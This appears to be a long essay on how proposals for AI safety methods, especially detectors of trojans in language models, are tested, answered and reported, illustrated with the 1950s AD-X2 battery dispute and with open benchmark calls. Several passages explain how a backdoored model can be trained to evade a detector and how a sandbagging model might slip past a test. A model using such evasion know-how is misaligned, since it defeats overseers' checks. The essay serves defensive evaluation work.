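The problem has outlasted those episodes. Rando and colleagues describe even its simplest version, small changes to images, as "largely unsolved". In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to fool commercial chatbots that can read images. They report that no defence yet works in practice, has mathematical guarantees and scales to large models all at once. Training a model on altered images helps, but it takes a lot of computation for large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary images.

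Defences for language models can also pass their original tests and later fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that broke 12 well-known defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

There may be fewer such refutations in future. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that researchers had bypassed, but says this is unlikely to continue with language models because attacks on them need so much computing. The 12 defences broken later that year suggest that this prediction was too pessimistic about the best-equipped teams. It may still be right about everyone else, in which case a defence may remain unrefuted only because nobody had enough computing to attack it.

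### The duty to attack one's own method

These failures led researchers to expect more of anyone who proposes a defence. Athalye and colleagues call an attempt at an adaptive attack a "necessary component" of any proposal. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that once people have built a defence, they must switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that it does not work.

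Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the method works, as cryptographers do with ciphers. The proposer may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by using the system. For a method that asks a chatbot 200 questions, the questions could be secret if the proposer draws new ones each time, but the rule for choosing them could not. If the whole procedure is secret, a passed trial does not show how well the method would work once people knew how it worked.

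To attack the method, the proposer takes a model with a trojan and trains it to answer the method's questions as a clean model would, while keeping the trojan. If the trojan still works and the method doesn't detect it, the method has failed. The proposer should then repair the method and attack the repaired version, or claim less for it.

If the attack fails, the proposer should report what they tried, how long they spent and what went wrong. The attack may have failed only because of a bug in its code, so Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure against the new method is no evidence that the method is secure.

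A critic should attack the claim that the proposer made. Showing that the method misses flaws outside that claim doesn't refute the claim, but the finding may still be useful research and may persuade a buyer to look for another method.

### Proposers without the skill or the computers

The duty to try to break one's own method is hard for outsiders to meet. Most of the thirteen teams in the 2020 study could publish at the best conferences, and they still failed to find attacks that worked. Anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves (Schneier's law), so a newcomer's failure to break their own method gives the recipient very little evidence that it works.

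Bayes' rule shows how little a passed trial can prove. Suppose a method has a 1% chance of being good before the trial, and a skilled critic breaks nine bad methods in ten and never appears to break a good one. If the method survives, its odds of being good are multiplied by ten, which raises the chance to about 9%. If the critic is a novice who breaks only one bad method in five, the odds are multiplied by 1.25, and the chance rises to about 1.2%.

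A language model could do some of the attacking. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences against adversarial examples on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled homework exercises but only 13% of those from real research. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones, which is about as good as the novice in the example. These figures date from March 2025, and today's models would probably do better. A proposer who cites an agent's failure to break a method should still say how often that agent breaks methods known to be bad.

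A proposer may also lack computing power. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot through its website cannot retrain it to evade their method. They may be able to retrain a small open model on a rented machine, which would show whether the method works in the easiest case, and they should claim no more than that. Athalye and colleagues reject defences that assume an attacker has little computing power, and a real attacker will not be limited to the proposer's budget.

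An easier step for outsiders is to make the method simple for others to attack. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods in the 2017 study because they couldn't get the code, even after asking the authors. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them. When Carlini had the code, he needed only an afternoon. A proposer who sends working code, a test model and one command that runs everything may cut a critic's work from two weeks to two days.

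It seems fair to ask every proposer to make an honest attempt to attack their own method, but it seems unfair to refuse to read a proposal because that attempt was weak. The recipient needs to see the method tested against a strong attack before relying on it against people who want to defeat it. If the proposer can't provide that test, whoever intends to rely on the method should arrange it, for the same reason that they should pay for the trial.

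### Flaws that nobody planted

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that attacking a method is useful even if the method is meant for flaws that arise by accident, which nobody is trying to get past it. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a determined attacker may find one quickly. If a powerful attacker cannot make the system fail, it probably won't fail by chance either.

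A method that withstands a strong adaptive attack will probably cope with accidental flaws of the same kind, but one that fails may still catch most of them. A smoke detector is useful even though an arsonist could remove its battery. A successful attack is therefore only weak evidence that a method handles accidental flaws badly, and tests on natural cases matter more.

There are two exceptions. A model that sandbags because it recognises a test is itself trying to get past the method, even if no person intended that. It might also have learned how the method works, if somebody published a description before the model's training data was collected.

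In the other exception, a developer unintentionally carries out what is in effect an adaptive attack while trying to make the model safe. Suppose the developer's training process produces the flaw every time, and the method misses one flawed model in five. After each alarm, the developer retrains the model with small changes and runs the method again, stopping when there is no alarm. If each version has an independent one-in-five chance of being missed, a flawed model will pass within ten attempts about 89% of the time.

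## Answering the proposer, and the channels that accept proposals

A proposer who receives only the reply "We are unable to use your method" can't tell whether nobody opened the letter or three people spent a week on the code. They will probably assume the worst, or whatever is most convenient for them.

### Five answers

| Answer | What the recipient has done | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
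| Not read | Glanced at the title, if that | A shorter letter, or a different reader |
| Read but not pursued | Read it and decided to spend the time on something else | Evidence that makes success more likely |
| Unproven | Weighed the evidence and found too little | The missing evidence, which the reply should name |
| Refuted | Found a counterexample, or seen the method fail an agreed trial | A new version that survives the same counterexample or passes a new trial |
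| Promising | Found enough to justify more work | A failure in the next test |

Only "refuted" means that the method fails to do what the proposer claimed. "Not read" and "read but not pursued" are decisions about the recipient's time, so the proposer can't disprove them. Recipients often find these two answers rude and write something like "the approach is unsound" instead, and then have to defend a judgement they never made.

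Here is a reply for an unproven method, with invented details:

> Thank you for your letter of 3 March. I spent 20 minutes on it and read the summary and the results, but not the appendix. You report that the method flagged 11 of 12 models with planted trojans. You don't mention any clean models, so I can't tell how often it raises false alarms. I have not run the code and have no opinion on whether the method works. If you send the method's results on 20 clean models that you didn't use to develop it, I will read the letter again.

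And here is one for a refuted claim:

> I read your procedure in full but did not run it. You say it finds any trojan in any chatbot by asking 200 fixed questions. If the trigger is a random string of 40 characters, none of your questions will contain it and the chatbot will pass, so the claim is false as written. The method might still find trojans triggered by common words, but I have not checked. I would read a version that claims only to find those and reports results on new models. Changing the 200 questions would not be enough, because the same counterexample would still work.

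Both replies are short because the recipient only has to copy out notes made while reading. Neither promises a trial.

The answer "promising" needs the most care, because the proposer will quote it. In 1942 the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, tested a waterproof paint called Aquella at its promoter's request. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, recounts that after two summer months the Bureau rated two painted walls "excellent" and two "good". By the following May, three were "good" and one was "poor". The Bureau had marked the first report confidential but had not called it preliminary, and it probably never sent the promoter the second report. In 1944 a New York City board published the first report in full and approved the paint. After two magazines praised Aquella, more than 20,000 people wrote to the Bureau about it.

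A recipient who calls a method promising should also say how little testing they have done. If a later result is worse, they should send it to everyone who received the first result.

### A battery additive and the US Senate

A few years later the Bureau had a much worse dispute, with a proposer whose product it had rejected. Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer from California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said could revive dead car batteries. In April 1948 his consultant Merle Randall, a retired chemistry professor and co-author of a well-known textbook, wrote to the Bureau about the powder.

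The Bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. George Vinal, who ran its battery work, put Randall's letter aside. When Randall wrote again, Vinal replied that AD-X2 was made of two common salts the Bureau already knew were useless in batteries. That December the director, Edward Condon, told a senator that the product did not differ significantly from others the Bureau had tested, so there was no need to go further.

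This was a reasonable case of "read but not pursued". According to Physics Today, the Bureau said in 1953 that it had tested 100 commercial additives over the previous quarter century. If none of 100 similar products works, the share that work is probably below about 3%, by the same arithmetic as for false alarms on clean models.

But the Bureau had also been sending anyone who asked about additives a circular saying that they did not materially improve batteries. Ritchie complained that the Bureau was condemning his product "without the benefit of trial". He had a point. The Bureau did not have to test AD-X2, but it did have to support what it told the public about such products.

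Vinal then made matters worse. In January 1949 he quietly tested AD-X2 on two batteries and found no reason to change his mind. When a business group asked him to test it in June, he answered that the Bureau tested commercial products only at a government agency's request, and did not mention that he had already tested this one. In 1950 the Bureau let the group announce that the Bureau had tested AD-X2 and seen no benefit. A year later, Ritchie was still asking whether the Bureau had ever tested it.

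#### The blind test

Ritchie asked his distributors to write to their senators. In the second half of 1951, 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the Bureau, some more than once. The battery staff spent so much time on replies that they wrote a standard memorandum to send instead. They noticed that the writers first complained that the Bureau had not tested AD-X2, then that it had run only laboratory tests, and finally that it had run the wrong tests.

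Condon's successor, Allen Astin, decided to settle the matter with a test that Ritchie had helped design. In 1952 Astin's staff treated a randomly chosen half of a set of batteries, and only he knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The electrical measurements showed no benefit either.

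Before the test, Astin had written to Ritchie that if it did not establish the product's usefulness, "I will expect you to concur". But a few days before it began, the two sides were still arguing about when to dilute the battery acid. Astin thought they had reached a compromise, but nobody wrote it down. Ritchie now said he had never agreed to it, called it a "ruinous deviation", and listed nine other departures from his procedure.

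A signed page would have made that excuse harder to believe. It probably would not have satisfied Ritchie, who had rejected every earlier test, but by then Astin also had to persuade the senators.

#### A real effect without a benefit

Staff of the Senate's small business committee then asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to test AD-X2. In December 1952 the committee announced that MIT had found real effects, and Ritchie's new scientific adviser said the results gave "complete support" to the manufacturer's claims. The press release left out a comment by a member of the MIT team, who could not say that the effect did any good in normal use.

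When the Bureau tried to repeat eight of MIT's findings, it confirmed only one, that treated batteries produced smaller bubbles while charging. The effect appeared only when the acid was far weaker than in a working car battery, and ordinary mixtures of the same two salts produced it too. A trojan detector that picks up only extra training has the same weakness, because the difference it finds is real but doesn't support the claim that it detects trojans.

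#### The director's dismissal and return

In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, barred Ritchie from doing business by mail. The new secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, was sympathetic to him and had been a director of a company that used AD-X2. The postmaster general suspended the order after three days, at the request of Weeks and a senator. On 24 March an assistant secretary told Astin to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place".

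Scientists protested at once, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. On 17 April Weeks let Astin stay on temporarily. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024), he also promised to treat the National Academy of Sciences as the final judge of the Bureau's work on AD-X2. In August he kept Astin on permanently. The Academy's ten-member committee reported in October that the Bureau's battery testing was excellent and that the data supported the Bureau's view of AD-X2. The committee recommended that the Bureau stop testing the product's merit.

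Ritchie could have questioned how independent this review was. The Academy's president also sat on the committee that oversaw the Bureau, and had refused to arrange a review unless Weeks kept Astin on for the time being. Still, the reviewers included chemists, engineers and statisticians from outside the Bureau, and the Bureau's staff could give them years of written records. A laboratory that expects an appeal would do better to agree on the reviewers with the proposer before anyone knows the result.

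#### Why the tests did not persuade the senators

At the Senate hearings in June, the committee's chairman kept asking Astin how so many experienced businessmen could go on buying a product that didn't work. Astin answered that a fleet owner would have useful evidence only if he had treated half of his batteries and compared them with the rest.

Martin (2025), a historian of science, writes that the Bureau's staff had a likely explanation for why customers were satisfied. The instructions told customers to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any powder. But Astin would speak only about what he knew for certain, so he left the senators' best question largely unanswered. He could have offered the explanation as a guess and said how to test it.

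Martin also argues that each further layer of evidence, from laboratory measurements to statistical analysis, made the Bureau's conclusion more credible to scientists but gave sceptical laypeople something else to quibble with. He concludes that the scientists won because they organised well, not because they persuaded the politicians on the facts.

The later rulings support him. In August 1953 the Post Office cancelled its order because it could not prove that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission accused him of false advertising, but in 1955 its hearing examiner ruled that the customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence and that the commission's lawyers had not met their burden of proof. The full commission dropped the case in 1956.

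The lawyers had the burden of proof because they made the accusation. Their failure to prove it did not show that AD-X2 worked. Ritchie then advertised his product as government-tested and approved, and in 1960 the commission ordered him to stop.

NIST's history also mentions a field test that the Academy's committee had requested. In 1953 the staff treated three of the six cells in the Bureau's own power supply and returned all six to service. Ten and a half years later, the treated cells had on average only 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated cells. Six cells are too few to prove much, and by then the dispute over the product had mostly ended.

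### Open calls that set the burden in advance

Ritchie and the Bureau argued for years about which test would count. The organisers of an open call choose the test before anyone enters, as the Alignment Research Center did for its contest on latent knowledge and the TrojAI programme did for its public leaderboard.

#### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money to anyone who found a task on which they did worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe what each entrant had to supply:

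- a set of at least 300 examples with correct answers, and preferably about 1,000;
- graphs showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them;
- a written argument that the task mattered.

An entrant therefore had to produce some evidence before the organisers did any work. The organisers then ran the task on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants could not use, in case someone had picked examples that fooled only GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions. Without this check, someone could have won by swapping the "true" and "false" labels on easy questions, since better models would then score worse. On the winning tasks, people agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time.

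The contest received 50 entries in its first round and 49 in its second. First-round entrants got feedback and could revise their tasks and enter again. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, one more than they had planned. They did not award any second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize, because no task met the criteria for either.

In one winning task, a model had to write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models were more likely to finish the original quotation. In another, the model had to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct it.

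Most of the results held on the private models, but many reversed on larger ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance began to improve again on six of the 11 tasks as models grew further. McKenzie and colleagues put the number at seven, though on three of these the largest models still scored below the smallest. The winners' claims were true of the models they tested, but anyone who assumed the trend would continue would have been wrong on about half the tasks. A detection method that works on this year's models could likewise fail on later ones.

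#### BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam

BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, required much less of proposers. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), anyone could submit a task, and reviewers judged it on ten criteria, including the author's justification for it. The collection grew to more than 200 tasks. Its organisers wanted people to keep submitting tasks because people tend to abandon a test once models match human scores on it.

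*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, required less of each contributor but filtered contributions more strictly. Each question needed a clear answer that others could verify but nobody could quickly find online. Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' system put it to leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate-level training then gave feedback, and experts and the organisers made the final choice.

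The automatic filter also favours bad questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong official answers, and that models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter lets through 95 good questions and all 50 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 34%. The human reviewers then have to find the bad ones. Phan and colleagues evidently did not expect their reviewers to catch them all, since they asked the public to report faulty questions after the release.

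Proposers can make the same mistake when they collect questions meant to "expose" a model. The harder they look for questions that every model gets wrong, the more often the question itself will be faulty, so someone else should check the answers.

#### Recent calls

Some recent collections require far more work per task. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI on research projects in 11 scientific fields, kept 60 tasks from 21 researchers after five rounds of human review, which took more than 1,100 review assignments, or about 18 per task kept. It describes "broad participation", but that doesn't mean strangers were invited to contribute. The Inspect Evals register, which opened in May 2026, accepts tests from anyone whose code passes its checks.

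These collections take questions and tasks for models, so a detection method does not fit any of them well. Its proposer can sometimes submit part of it, such as the 200 questions with a rule for scoring the answers, but that part would be a test, not a method for finding trojans.

An organiser seeking detection methods could reuse most of the Inverse Scaling Prize's rules. Entrants would submit frozen code and its results on, say, 20 published models, half of them clean. The organiser would run the code on hidden models and let entrants revise it once.

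### Reporting a flaw to a developer

A proposer whose method has found a flaw in a particular model can report the flaw and leave the method for later. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report such flaws in general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots. Its 34 authors included lawyers, security experts and AI researchers.

#### The form

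The first part of the proposal is a standard report. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list what it should contain:

- the system involved, and when the problem occurred;
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it;
- the policies that it violates;
- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first;
- for bad outputs, figures on how often they appear in response to the relevant prompts.

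If a method for finding trojans also reveals the trigger, the proposer could write, "The model gave out private data in 46 of 50 conversations with this phrase in the prompt, and in none of 50 without it."

But if the method only flags a model as flawed, the proposer can't complete the form, because there is no harmful output to reproduce or count. The form also has no obvious place to report the method's false alarms on other models, which a developer who received many reports from one method would want to know about.

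#### Disclosure programmes and safe harbours

Under the second part, developers would set up disclosure programmes, each with a published policy and a page where people could report flaws, anonymously if they wished, and stay in touch while the developer reproduced and fixed the problem. Longpre and Appel say that many companies offer only an email address. Developers who pay for reports on AI systems often pay only for reports of security flaws, as the curl project did with its bounty.

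Longpre and Appel want the programmes to cover safety and trustworthiness too. That would help someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but a general detection method still would not be eligible, because the programmes would take reports of flaws. The twelve systems in the later survey also took reports of flaws. A proposer should assume that such a programme accepts only concrete flaws unless its rules mention methods, and should write to a researcher about the method.

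The policy should also include a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the programme's rules. This matters to people who develop methods as well as those who report flaws. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and someone who sends a chatbot 200 questions every night to see how it behaves could be doing both. A safe harbour would protect that work even if the researcher found nothing. It would not oblige the company to reply or give the researcher more access than an ordinary customer has.

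#### Shared coordination

The third part is a central office called a Disclosure Coordination Center. A flaw in one system often exists in others like it, and several companies may be involved in a single product, so a researcher may not know whom to tell. The office would pass each report to everyone who might need it, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public.

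Ritchie's campaign suggests another advantage of a central office. A developer has an obvious interest in dismissing a report about its own product, and a proposer who suspects this motive may go to the press or to politicians. A central office could at least confirm that the developer received the report and say how the developer answered. But the office would receive many bad reports, and unless it hired people to sort through them, it would just move the problem from many inboxes to one.

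### Access for chosen evaluators

In 2026 leading AI developers promised to give selected outside evaluators access to their systems. This changes little directly for an uninvited proposer, who still has only the access the public has. Longpre and Appel distinguish evaluators who work for the developer, those under contract to it, and those with neither relationship. A selected evaluator is close to the second kind, and an uninvited proposer is the third.

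The proposer might benefit indirectly from an evaluator who has access to a model's weights. The evaluator could run the proposer's frozen code on the model, which the proposer would never see, and report only the verdict. The evaluator is also less likely than the developer to want the method to find nothing, though an evaluator who hopes to be selected again still has some stake in the result.

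However, such evaluators will probably receive many requests and have little time for them. They may also have agreed to keep their results confidential, so the proposer might never learn what happened. Developers could help by letting evaluators spend a small part of their time on outsiders' methods and publish the results for each one. Until they do, a proposer will have a better chance with an evaluator if the method has already passed a trial on published models, because the evaluator then only needs to provide access.
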